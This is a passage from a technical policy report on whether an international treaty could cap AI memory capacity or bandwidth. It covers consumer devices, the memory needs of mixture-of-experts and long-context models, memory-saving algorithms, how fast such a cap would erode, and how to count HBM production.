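The performance rule is the best of the four for a cap meant to last, but it starts to cover ordinary devices as the threshold falls. A modern server processor normally has about twelve memory modules, and twelve of the DDR5 modules in Ma and Patterson's comparison deliver a total of about 0.6 TB/s. AMD has announced 1.6 TB/s for its Venice server processors, the same as the 950PR. Sony has sold more than 90 million PlayStation 5s, each with 16 GB of GDDR and 0.45 TB/s of bandwidth, and their combined bandwidth equals that of about 12 million H100s.

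Phones are too slow to count under a performance rule, but many have their memory stacked on the processor and would count under the same-package rule. If half of the 1.2 billion phones shipped each year had 8 GB stacked this way, they would add 4.8 billion GB annually. The 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026 would hold at most 1.7 billion GB, at 288 GB each. A 5 percent error in the estimate for phones would equal the memory of 3 million H100s, so a country could hide many accelerators within that error. Inspectors would also need records from phone makers, shops and ordinary businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

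Negotiators could keep most of these devices out by counting memory only on chips above a certain arithmetic speed. A floor of 1,600 TPP, one of the thresholds in the older export rules, would exclude the PlayStation 5, at about 330, and the Mac Studio, at roughly 900, but include the H20, the L40S and the RTX 5090. It would also include the PlayStation 5 Pro. Sony gives that console's speed as 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 2,400, which is slightly more than the H20's. Only its much slower memory, at 0.58 TB/s, distinguishes it from the H20, which the United States restricted. Some server processors have units for matrix arithmetic and could exceed the floor too, so negotiators might have to specify by name whether such devices count.

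An arithmetic floor also weakens one of the arguments for capping memory, because inspectors would have to determine a chip's arithmetic speed before they knew whether its memory counted. They could do this once for each chip model rather than for every chip.

The location of gaming cards and consoles matters more than their number. Machines scattered among homes have far slower connections than the ones that eliminated most of Jiang and colleagues' speed-up, so they could not work together efficiently on a large model. They can be useful when gathered in one building, as in 2010, when the US Air Force built a supercomputer from about 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles. An agreement could therefore leave consumer devices out of the national total but count them once someone connects enough of them in one place. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already defines a cluster partly by the speed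 of the links between machines, and a memory cap could use the same test.

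## Memory needs of mixture-of-experts and long-context models

The computing used to train a language model was once a fair guide to how much memory the finished model needed, because both grew with the number of parameters. Mixture-of-experts models weakened that link because they use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Long reasoning and agents weakened it further because they fill memory with text processed after training.

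### Training FLOP and weight memory

Two formulas give the usual estimates:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

weight memory = total parameters × bytes per parameter

The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to run the model on a token and four to work out the corrections. In a dense model, every parameter is active for every token, so the same parameter count goes into both formulas. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token.

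Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model in a family that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token, so only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters are active for each token. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as training a dense model with 22 billion parameters on the same text. At 16 bits per parameter, the dense model's weights would take up 44 GB and fit on one H100, while Qwen3-235B-A22B's weights take up about 470 GB. Kim and colleagues point out that this is nearly all the memory of six H100s, before counting any user's KV cache.

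The Qwen3 family also includes a dense model, Qwen3-32B. If it was trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, its training took 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 45 percent more than the larger mixture-of-experts model, but its weights need only 64 GB. Before further training, the mixture-of-experts model scored higher on the general-knowledge test MMLU (87.8 against 83.6) and on a mathematics test (71.8 against 61.6), though slightly lower on graduate-level science questions. Ranking the two by training FLOP would therefore place the dense model higher, even though it needs less memory and is probably less capable.

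An operator can't save much memory by storing unused experts elsewhere, because the router doesn't choose experts until each token arrives. A Qwen3-235B-A22B layer uses 6 percent of its experts at each step with one user, but would use about 87 percent with 32 users if the router chose experts independently for each token.

Large enough batches are also harder to reach, because each expert handles only one sixteenth of the tokens. An H100 cluster would need about 4,700 simultaneous users, instead of 295, before arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth limited the experts' work, and each user needs a cache in memory.

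### The open models of 2026

The table compares the Qwen3 models with four open models from 2026. The DeepSeek figures are from the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026) gives the figures for Mistral Large 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives those for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The FLOP and memory columns follow from the two formulas.

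| Model | Total parameters, billions | Active parameters, billions | Training tokens, trillions | Training FLOP | Weights at 16 bits, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 32 | 36 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 22 | 36 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 568 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,200 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,000 | 49 | Unknown | Unknown | 2,000 |
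| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 | 104 | Unknown | Unknown | 5,600 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about a third as much FLOP to train as Qwen3-32B but needs almost nine times the memory at the same precision. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 4 have the same number of active parameters, so training them on equal amounts of text would take the same FLOP, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 60 percent more memory. The gap between training FLOP and memory has also widened, since Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 9 percent of its parameters for each token and the 2026 models use between 3 and 5 percent.

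Developers can increase a model's memory requirement and its training compute separately. A.X K2, a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters, has 256 experts, up from 192 in its predecessor, but the same 33 billion active parameters, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The change raised the memory requirement but not the training FLOP per token. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company developed K3.1 Pro from its earlier model Kimi K3 by using far more computing for reinforcement learning. The number of parameters did not change, and the score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 56 to 61.2 percent.

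The 16-bit column makes the models comparable, but operators usually run the newest ones in a format with fewer bits. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about 1.4 TB at 4 bits, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Actual 4-bit files are somewhat larger than a quarter of the 16-bit size because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes 156 GB instead of 142 GB, based on the sizes in *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026).

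Even at 4 bits, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, take up more than 1,280 GB. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start monitoring clusters at that amount of memory, so an unmonitored cluster could not hold the model without moving part of it to slower memory. Such a cluster could hold DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which takes up about 800 GB.

A limit on either memory or training FLOP would push developers to use more of the other. The Qwen team found that its mixture-of-experts models matched dense ones with a fifth of the active parameters, so a developer short of training FLOP has good reason to use experts and buy more memory. A developer short of memory would have reason to train dense models instead. If the same ratio held for the largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, a dense model with 110 billion parameters would match it. The dense model would need 220 GB of memory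 instead of 470 GB, but five times the training FLOP. A memory cap would therefore constrain a country less if it had spare computing power.

### The KV cache

The other large item in memory is the KV cache. For the standard design of attention, its size in bytes is

2 × L × H × D × b × T × U

where

- 2 stands for the two lists of numbers, a key and a value, that the model stores each time;
- L is the number of layers;
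- H is the number of key-value heads, which are separate sets of keys and values within a layer;
- D is the head dimension, or how many numbers each key or value contains;
- b is the number of bytes per number, which is 2 at 16 bits;
- T is the number of tokens in the text so far, including the prompt and the answer;
- U is the number of users the chips are serving at that moment.

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and 8 key-value heads, with a head dimension of 128. *Reviser* (2026) gives the same head dimension for the model's predecessor, Qwen2.5-32B. Each token adds 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, about a quarter of a megabyte, to the key-value cache, so a request of 8,000 tokens needs 2.1 GB.

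On an 80 GB H100, the weights leave 16 GB for caches. Wang and colleagues round each request's cache to 2 GB and calculate that at most eight requests fit at once, but only seven fit with the unrounded figure.

At 128,000 tokens, the longest text the model accepts, one user's cache takes 33.6 GB. That is twice the space left on the chip, so a single H100 can't serve one such user. Its memory runs out at about 61,000 tokens. Serving seven users with texts of 128,000 tokens takes four H100s, although the model and its training FLOP are unchanged.

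Cache size doesn't follow the number of parameters either. Qwen3-235B-A22B has more layers than Qwen3-32B, 94 instead of 64, but only four key-value heads. Its cache is about a quarter smaller per token, although its weights take up seven times as much memory. To estimate how much memory a service needs, an inspector would have to know the model's size and design, and the length of its users' texts.

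### Longer texts, reasoning and agents

Models can now process much longer texts. According to Li and colleagues, Grok-1, a model from 2024, could handle 8,000 tokens, while in 2025 Qwen3 could handle 128,000 and DeepSeek's models 160,000. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro accept about a million.

Newer kinds of attention offset part of this growth. For a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 would. But DeepSeek used most of this reduction to allow longer texts. If V3.2's limit was 160,000 tokens, a user at V4-Pro's limit still takes up about 60 percent as much memory as a user at V3.2's limit.

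Reasoning models fill the cache with their own writing. Before answering, they write out intermediate steps, and every token of those steps stays in the cache while the model continues. *Qwen3 Technical Report* found that allowing more of this text consistently improved results. The effect on memory is larger than the token count suggests, because a long answer takes up more space and also takes longer to finish. For a prompt of P tokens and an answer of n tokens written at a steady speed, the memory used multiplied by the time it is in use grows with

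P × n + n²/2

Researchers already use answers of 16,000 tokens in reinforcement learning. Such an answer is 32 times as long as one of 500 tokens, but if both follow a 2,000-token prompt, it uses about 140 times as much memory-time (the amount of memory occupied multiplied by how long it is occupied). At 40 tokens per second, the short answer occupies memory for about 12 seconds and the long one for nearly seven minutes.

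Some models also keep the reasoning from earlier turns. According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of the model, Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, by default at the highest of three levels. The user's software has to send back all the previous reasoning with each new message, so a long conversation carries much more text than the user sees.

Operators also want memory so they can keep caches between turns. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its models received 608 billion input tokens a day, 342 billion of which were already in a cache. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that reusing caches this efficiently can require up to four times as much cache memory, though operators can keep idle caches in server memory.

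Agents process long texts and work for long periods. In Jiang and colleagues' coding data, the median step had 119,000 tokens cached. On Qwen3-32B, that cache would take 31 GB, about fifteen times as much as an 8,000-token chat. Agents' tasks are also getting larger. In one of Moonshot's internal tests, K3.1 Pro built a simulation of a walking human over 167 separate assignments and 420 reviews. Any reviewers running at the same time would each have needed a cache.

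Condensing old text can reduce this demand, however. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Kimi K3 scored 90.4 when it used its full window of a million tokens and 91.2 when its software condensed the text each time it reached 300,000 tokens. An operator short of memory could probably do the same with many agents and lose little performance, at least on tasks where most of the old text no longer matters.

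### How many copies and agents fit

One copy of a model's weights can serve many users, so an operator can run more agents than it has copies in memory. The operator needs at least one copy for each separate group of chips and a cache for each agent. Pooling chips into larger groups reduces the number of copies needed, which leaves room for more agents in the same amount of memory.

The quick-start command in vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) splits one copy of the model across eight chips. Eight B300s have 2,304 GB of memory, and the weights take up 1,400 GB, which leaves about 900 GB. If each agent needs 5 GB of cache, one eight-chip server can run 180 agents, and eight separate servers can run 1,440. If the operator instead connects the same 64 chips and spreads a single copy over them, about 17,000 GB is free, enough for 3,400 agents. The cloud provider Hyperstack reports that Moonshot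 recommends groups of 64 or more chips. In very large groups, the weights take up only a small share of memory, so the number of agents approaches total memory divided by cache per agent.

A capacity cap that removed most of the memory in Mistral's training cluster would still leave room for the training state of a trillion-parameter model. Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Franzen. If each chip has 192 GB, like the B200, the cluster has 768 TB. The model's 16 TB of training state is 2 percent of that.

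After training, the company could divide the same chips into groups of 64, with one 4-bit copy of the model per group, and have room for about 146,000 agents, each using 5 GB of memory. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, each agent could generate about 40 tokens per second. If a cap then halved each chip's memory without reducing its computing speed, the training run would still fit easily, but the number of agents would fall by slightly more than half.

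### Whether copies are worth limiting

The case for limiting copies of a trained model is that it is cheap to duplicate. A model that can find weaknesses in software as well as a human attacker can work on thousands of targets at once, which one person cannot do. Many copies could also run AI research experiments in parallel, speeding up the development of the next model.

A limit on training does not affect models that already exist. Developers cannot recall published weights, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months in the length of tasks they can handle. Once a dangerous model is in circulation, the hardware needed to run it is one of the few things an agreement can still limit.

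The main objection to a national cap is that nearly all the agents it would remove are doing ordinary work. DeepSeek's models wrote 168 billion tokens a day in early 2025, presumably mostly for people who wanted help with code, homework or documents. Users with long medical or legal files would feel a shortage before people asking short questions, because longer texts take more memory. A tight cap would also conflict with Scher and colleagues' aim of leaving existing models in use.

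A government that wanted to run a dangerous project could give it priority over public use. A thousand agents at 5 GB each, plus one 4-bit copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, need 6,400 GB of memory. That is 80 H100s or 23 B300s, a tiny fraction of the chips Nvidia sells in a year. Any national cap loose enough for a normal economy would leave room for hundreds of such projects, so it would restrict the public before it restricted the project.

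The objection is convincing for harms that a few hundred or a few thousand agents could cause, which may include serious cyberattacks, but weaker for harms that depend on scale. A government that wanted to replace its whole AI research workforce with several million agents could not hide them within the margin of a national cap, and would have to take memory away from its own companies and citizens. A cap therefore makes more sense as a limit on mass automation than as a defence against a small secret project.

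For small projects, the monitoring threshold for individual sites is a better tool. The 6,400 GB cluster has five times the draft treaty's limit, so its owner would have to declare it. But this threshold also misses some clusters that run smaller models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes 156 GB, so a 1,280 GB cluster would have room for about 220 agents without reaching the memory threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, this model matched the larger V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when given more time to think, but did worse on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks.

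## Algorithms that reduce the memory a model needs

A cap limits bytes of memory or bytes read per second, but the parties care about what models can do within that limit. Researchers keep finding ways to run equally good models with fewer bytes, or to read those bytes less often. Judging by DeepSeek's recent models, the memory needed for a given level of ability falls roughly fourfold a year, somewhat faster than the training FLOP needed to reach it.

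### Sharing and compressing keys and values

A model's attention layers contain many heads that work in parallel. For each new token, a head compares a query with the stored keys of earlier tokens to decide how much of each token's value to use. In the original design, every head stored its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which dates from 2023, several heads share one set. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, storing the keys and values for 128,000 tokens would take 68.7 GB in Llama 2 7B, which uses the original design, but takes 17.2 GB in Llama 3 8B, which has a quarter as many sets. Most models now use grouped-query attention, so they already have this saving.

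Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short list of numbers per token, called the latent, instead of keys and values. The model computes the latent by multiplying its representation of the token by a matrix, and each head later recovers its own keys and values from the latent by another multiplication. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048 for grouped-query attention in Qwen3-32B. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) reports a saving of about 4.5-fold in another large model, Ring-2.5-1T. The survey reports that the method matches or exceeds the original design's quality but requires extra arithmetic.

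Newer variants are designed to lose even less accuracy. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which all heads share one full set of keys and values, and each head has a small correction of its own. In models of up to 6.3 billion parameters, this design had the lowest error of those compared, and its cache was 45 to 53 percent the size of the original design's. That is a modest saving, since sharing among groups of four heads already cuts the cache to 25 percent.

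### Layers without a growing cache

Linear attention replaces the cache with a table of fixed size. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) gives the basic update as

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

where S is the table, k and v are the new token's key and value, and their product is a grid of numbers that links the two. To look something up, the model multiplies the table by a query. The table is as large after ten tokens as after a million, but the links overlap and blur. Newer versions therefore look up what the table already returns for a key and write in only the difference from the new value, while old entries fade.

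A fixed table can't hold every detail of a long text, so developers keep ordinary attention in some layers. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used three linear layers for each ordinary one in a 48-billion-parameter model. This shrank the cache by up to 75 percent and made decoding up to six times as fast with a million tokens. The mixed model also scored higher than one trained with the same recipe but with latent attention in every layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) adopts the same kind of linear layer and the same ratio, after tests in which that layer beat an earlier linear design by 2 to 6 percentage points in mathematics.

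Moonshot AI has since used the design at full scale. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 have no growing cache. It also notes that Moonshot has published K3's benchmark scores but no measurements of how its attention spreads over a million tokens, so worse performance on details in the middle of long texts could have gone unnoticed.

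A simpler method restricts most layers to the latest tokens. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), 27 of 32 layers keep only the last 128 tokens, and the other five keep every token. At 256,000 tokens, the cache takes 5 GiB instead of 32 GiB.

### Sparse attention

Sparse attention mainly reduces how much data is read from memory. In DeepSeek's version, a small component called the indexer scores every earlier token, using a short key stored for that purpose. The layer then reads only the entries with the highest scores. The other entries have to stay in memory because a later token may need them, so sparse attention alone makes a cap on memory bandwidth less restrictive, but not a cap on capacity. It can also be added after training, as in *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), which speeds up finished models by restricting which positions their remaining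 ordinary layers read.

DeepSeek's newer models also store less. V4 merges the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens the model's cache is about 2 percent of what a common form of grouped-query attention would need. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose layers also share entries. Only four of its 40 layers store entries for the whole text, and the others reuse those entries or look only at the last 128 tokens. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for each token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes, including 68 for the indexer's key, so each token adds 890 bytes to the cache.

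After a million tokens of text, the cache holds 0.89 GB. Generating the next token requires reading about a fifth of that, almost all of it indexer keys.

The table shows how much these methods have reduced the memory a model needs. The Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear figures are from *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Layers with a full-length cache | Bytes per token | Fixed part, MB | Total at 128,000 tokens, GB |
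|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first large model, 67B (2023) | 95 of 95 | 389,120 | 0 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 61 of 61 | 70,272 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 64 of 64 | 262,144 | 0 | 33.6 |
| Kimi Linear 48B (2025) | 7 of 27 | 8,064 | 44 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 16 of 64 | 65,536 | 155 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 4 of 40 | 890 | About 3 | 0.12 |

V4.1-Flash outperforms V4-Flash while using a quarter as much cache per token, but it is also a larger model trained on more text. The comparison shows that a model can perform well with a tiny cache, but not how much better the same model would be with a bigger one.

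### Fewer bits per number

Storing each number in fewer bits reduces both the memory capacity and the bandwidth a model needs, and it works on weights as well as caches. A 4-bit number has only sixteen possible values, so small groups of numbers share a scale factor. With one 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, each number takes up 4.5 bits on average.

In 2022 and 2023, researchers showed that they could round the weights of finished models to 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. Developers now usually simulate the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it. Moonshot AI did this for K3's weights and DeepSeek for V4's experts. In a 2025 paper, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia did even most of the arithmetic of pre-training in 4 bits. Its 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 62.62 percent for an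 8-bit version.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports only marginal losses from storing cache entries at about 4 bits instead of 8. DeepSeek left the entries for the last 128 tokens at 8 bits because they were more sensitive to rounding.

TurboQuant, which Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues published in 2025, needs no training. It randomly rotates each key or value, which is a list of numbers, to spread unusually large numbers evenly across the list. One fixed set of rounding levels then works for every list, and a one-bit correction removes the bias from rounding when the model compares keys with queries. On small open models, 3.5 bits per number gave the same quality as 16, and 2.5 bits gave slightly worse results. An operator could apply this method to an existing model immediately after a memory cap took effect.

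### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding saves only memory bandwidth. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it would process a prompt. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token. If each pass yields three tokens on average, the large model reads its weights once for every three tokens instead of three times. The acceptance rule keeps the quality of the text the same. Capacity needs rise a little because the draft model also takes up memory.

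Speculative decoding helps most when there are few users, because with many users batching already shares each read of the weights among many requests. The 2025 paper *EAGLE-3* reports speed-ups of up to 6.5-fold, but with 64 requests at once it reports only a 1.38-fold increase in total output. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash drafts five tokens at a time and checks fewer of them when the system is busy. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) uses speculative decoding for hybrid models when there are few simultaneous requests.

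Mixture-of-experts models gain less from speculative decoding because each drafted token may need different experts. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, checking six tokens would use about 32 percent of a layer's experts if each token's experts were chosen independently, five times as many as one token uses. So for a single user, most of the saving on expert weights disappears.

### Training with less memory

Standard training needs 16 bytes of training state per parameter, and half of that holds the two running averages kept by the Adam optimizer. A 2021 method stores each average in 8 bits, which reduces the total to about 10 bytes. DeepSeek now trains most of its models' parameters with Muon, an optimizer that keeps only one average. If that average takes 4 bytes, the total is 12 bytes. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that training also became faster and more stable.

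Developers can also save memory with recomputation, which discards many of the intermediate results of training and calculates them again when needed. The recalculated results are the same, so the model's quality doesn't suffer, but recomputing everything adds about a third to the arithmetic. DeepSeek recomputes only the results that need little arithmetic. Together with other measures, this limited the time added by a memory-intensive new component in V4 to 6.7 percent of the training stage it affected.

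These methods would do little to defeat a cap. Large clusters already have far more memory than the training state needs. Reducing the state from 16 to 12 bytes per parameter would let a cluster of sixteen H100s hold the state of a 107-billion-parameter model instead of an 80-billion-parameter one. But the larger model would take about 1.8 times as long to train, nearly three years instead of a year and a half, and recomputation would add to that time.

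### A combined example

Four H100s have 320 GB of memory, enough to run Qwen3-32B for seven users with texts of 128,000 tokens each. Suppose memory is capped at 320 GB and the operator considers two changes. The first is to use a version of the model with Qwen3.5-27B's attention, which has an ordinary cache in every fourth layer and 155 MB of fixed-size tables per user. The second is to store the weights and the cache at 4.5 bits per value, leaving the tables unchanged.

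| | Weights, GB | Memory per user, GB | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 33.6 | 7 |
| Hybrid attention | 64 | 8.5 | 29 |
| 4.5-bit storage | 18 | 9.4 | 32 |
| Both | 18 | 2.5 | 120 |

With both changes, the same cap allows 17 times as many users. A bandwidth cap would lose just as much of its effect. Each step still reads the full memory once, which takes about 24 milliseconds, so all 120 users could get the 42 tokens per second that the original seven got. The arithmetic would still be well within the chips' limits.

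The savings come close to multiplying here because the texts are so long. With texts of 8,000 tokens, hybrid attention alone allows 3.1 times as many users, and 4.5-bit storage alone allows 4.2 times as many. Together they allow 8.2 times as many, less than the 13 times that full multiplication would give, because the fixed tables take up more than half of each user's memory. For very short texts, hybrid attention increases memory use. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) finds that the tables in Qwen3.5 models are larger than the cache up to 768 tokens, so whether it is better to compress the tables or the cache depends on the length of the text.

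Savings also don't multiply when two methods remove the same redundancy. Latent attention replaces grouped-query attention, so an operator can't combine their savings. Methods that act on different things combine well. In Ring-2.5-1T, latent attention makes each layer's cache about 4.5 times smaller, and linear attention removes the cache from seven of every eight layers, which together make the whole cache about 36 times smaller.

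Once a model's cache is small enough, other operations limit its speed. *SketchSSM* (2026) measured three hybrid models at their largest batch sizes and found that linear attention, which has to read and update every user's tables at each step, took 42 to 75 percent of decode time. Shrinking the remaining cache would hardly speed up those models.

### How fast a memory cap would erode

The two trends to compare are the memory needed to run a model of given ability and the FLOP needed to train one.

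By a rough estimate, the memory needed to serve DeepSeek's models fell nearly eightfold, or about fourfold a year, between DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Flash, a better model. Serving 100 users, each with a text of 128,000 tokens, takes about 1,570 GB on V3, which was released in December 2024 (671 GB for the weights at 8 bits and 900 GB for the caches). V4-Flash, released about a year and a half later, takes about 200 GB (156 GB for the weights and 46 GB for the caches). In DeepSeek's tests, the base version of V4-Flash beats that of V3.2, an improved successor to V3, on most benchmarks.

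Caches alone have shrunk faster. DeepSeek's cache per token fell 437-fold between its first large model and V4.1-Flash, or about ninefold a year. Weights may also have shrunk faster, at least among small models. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score halves about every three and a half months, which would be an elevenfold reduction a year. That estimate is based on open models' scores on public tests. Developers can tune a small model to the test questions, so the figure is probably too high for general ability.

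Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Moonshot AI reports a similar gain of about 2.5-fold in scaling efficiency from Kimi K2 to K3, which came out a year later.

A memory cap would thus erode at least as fast as a FLOP cap, although the difference between fourfold and threefold is smaller than the uncertainty in either. Memory needs may fall faster partly because developers train smaller models on more text. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on more than twice as much text as V3, so the training FLOP fell only from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁴, while the number of parameters fell by 58 percent. The two reductions were closer for V4.1-Flash. Its base version roughly matches V4-Pro's with about a third of the parameters, and by the usual formula its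 training took 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 9.7 × 10²⁴. V4.1-Flash also has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, which it can keep in ordinary server memory.

Developers have to train a new model to benefit from a better training method, and inspectors might notice that training. But they can adopt a better way of storing the cache sooner, by updating the software for models already in use.

The memory a model needs may fall more slowly in future. Going from 16 bits to 4 saves three quarters, but developers can't keep making cuts that large, because a number can't take up less than one bit unless the model discards some numbers altogether. Caches are also becoming too small for further cuts to save much. In the V4-Flash example, they are less than a quarter of the total, so removing them entirely would only reduce the memory needed from about 200 GB to 156 GB. Any further savings would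 have to come from smaller weights.

### Saved memory and larger models

Defenders of a memory cap can reply that developers use much of the memory they save to build larger models. Kimi K2 had a trillion parameters (*Kimi K2* (2025)), which take up 1,000 GB at 8 bits. At 4 bits, a model of the same size would have needed 500 GB. Moonshot AI instead made K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a small model whose design cut the cache by three quarters.

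Similarly, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash needs about 2.7 GB less cache per user than V4-Flash at a million tokens, but its main weights take up about 134 GB more at 4 bits. It therefore uses less memory overall only when a group of chips serves more than about 50 such users.

This is good evidence that a cap would keep restricting the best models. As long as more memory makes a model better, a country at the cap will have a worse model than it would without the cap. Efficiency gains also wouldn't necessarily favor one rival over another. Epoch AI notes that algorithms that made Huawei less dependent on memory bandwidth would ease Nvidia's constraints too.

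But the growth of the best models doesn't make older ones harder to run. The parties may fear a specific ability, such as finding serious weaknesses in software without help. The memory needed for that ability keeps falling, whatever the leading companies do with the memory they save, so a fixed memory ceiling protects against it less each year.

### Falling ceilings and reviews

A treaty could lower its memory threshold on a schedule as algorithms improve, but the threshold would become too low to be practical within a few years. To keep pace with a fourfold annual improvement, the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 1,280 GB would have to fall to 320 GB after one year, 80 GB after two and 20 GB after three. A single H100 has 80 GB of memory, and one RTX 5090 gaming card has more than 20 GB.

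A falling national ceiling has a different problem, because it requires countries to give up hardware they have already bought. To match the same rate, they would have to retire three quarters of the permitted memory every year. A government might accept a ceiling that halved every two years, roughly as old chips wore out. That would slow the growth in capability, but the amount of work possible under the ceiling would still grow almost threefold a year.

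Periodic review would let the parties respond to discoveries that no schedule can predict. The reviews would have to be more frequent than those of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties hold a review conference every five years. If the memory needed for a given ability fell fourfold each year, it would fall about a thousandfold in five years. An annual review could use a fixed set of tests and record the smallest amount of memory with which any public model passed them while serving a set number of users. That would miss methods that companies kept secret, and developers would have some reason to hide their best results if publishing them led to a lower ceiling.

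Scher and colleagues would also restrict certain kinds of AI research, which could slow the algorithmic progress that weakens hardware limits. It would be hard to win support for restricting research on memory-saving methods, since these methods also make ordinary services cheaper and many are already public.

Reviews can also end in deadlock, especially if one side has just built up to the limit, so the default matters more than the review timetable. If the ceiling stays the same unless everyone agrees to lower it, a single party can block a cut while better algorithms make the ceiling less effective. If the ceiling falls by a modest amount each year unless the parties agree to suspend the cut, a party that wants to keep its memory has to persuade the others that algorithms have stopped improving.

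## Counting memory where it is made

Whatever ceiling the parties choose, inspectors need to know how much new memory each party is adding. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems convenient to count because three companies make nearly all of it. The best times to count it are late in production, when a finished stack passes its last test and when a packaging firm mounts it beside a logic die. Estimates from earlier steps are less reliable because they depend on the assumed yield, which can more than double the estimate, and because many of the machines involved can also make other products.

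### From wafer to finished stack

HBM starts as DRAM dies on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across that holds several hundred of them. Factories log wafers electronically as they move between machines, so an inspector could get a wafer count fairly easily. The dies already differ from ordinary DRAM at this stage because their design leaves room for vertical connections. Patel and colleagues report that SK Hynix's DDR4 stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while its HBM3 stores 0.16.

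The vertical connections are called through-silicon vias (TSVs). Etching machines cut deep holes into the wafer, and others line the holes and fill them with copper. The factory glues the wafer to a stiff carrier, grinds it down to a few tens of micrometres to expose the copper, and adds solder bumps on both sides. The top die of a stack needs no TSVs, so an inspector who counted wafers only at the TSV machines would miss one die in eight in an eight-layer stack.

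Dicing then separates the wafer into dies, so an inspector has to follow millions of small pieces instead of thousands of wafers. Bonding machines stack the dies on a base die. Each stack has exactly one base die, so the number delivered to the stacking line caps the number of stacks. SK Hynix buys the base dies for its HBM4 from TSMC, so inspectors could compare the two companies' records.

A counter on the bonding machines would be harder to interpret, because the same number of heating cycles would mean different numbers of stacks in different factories. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer in turn, while SK Hynix forms the joints together in a batch.

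At the final test, the maker runs each stack at its rated speed and rejects those that fail. An inspector can count working stacks of known capacity and bandwidth only after this test. A packaging firm then mounts each stack beside a logic die.

The table lists the main steps. The export-control column follows Epoch AI, except in the first row, which follows AI Frontiers.

| Step | What inspectors could count | Main toolmakers | Under US export control? |
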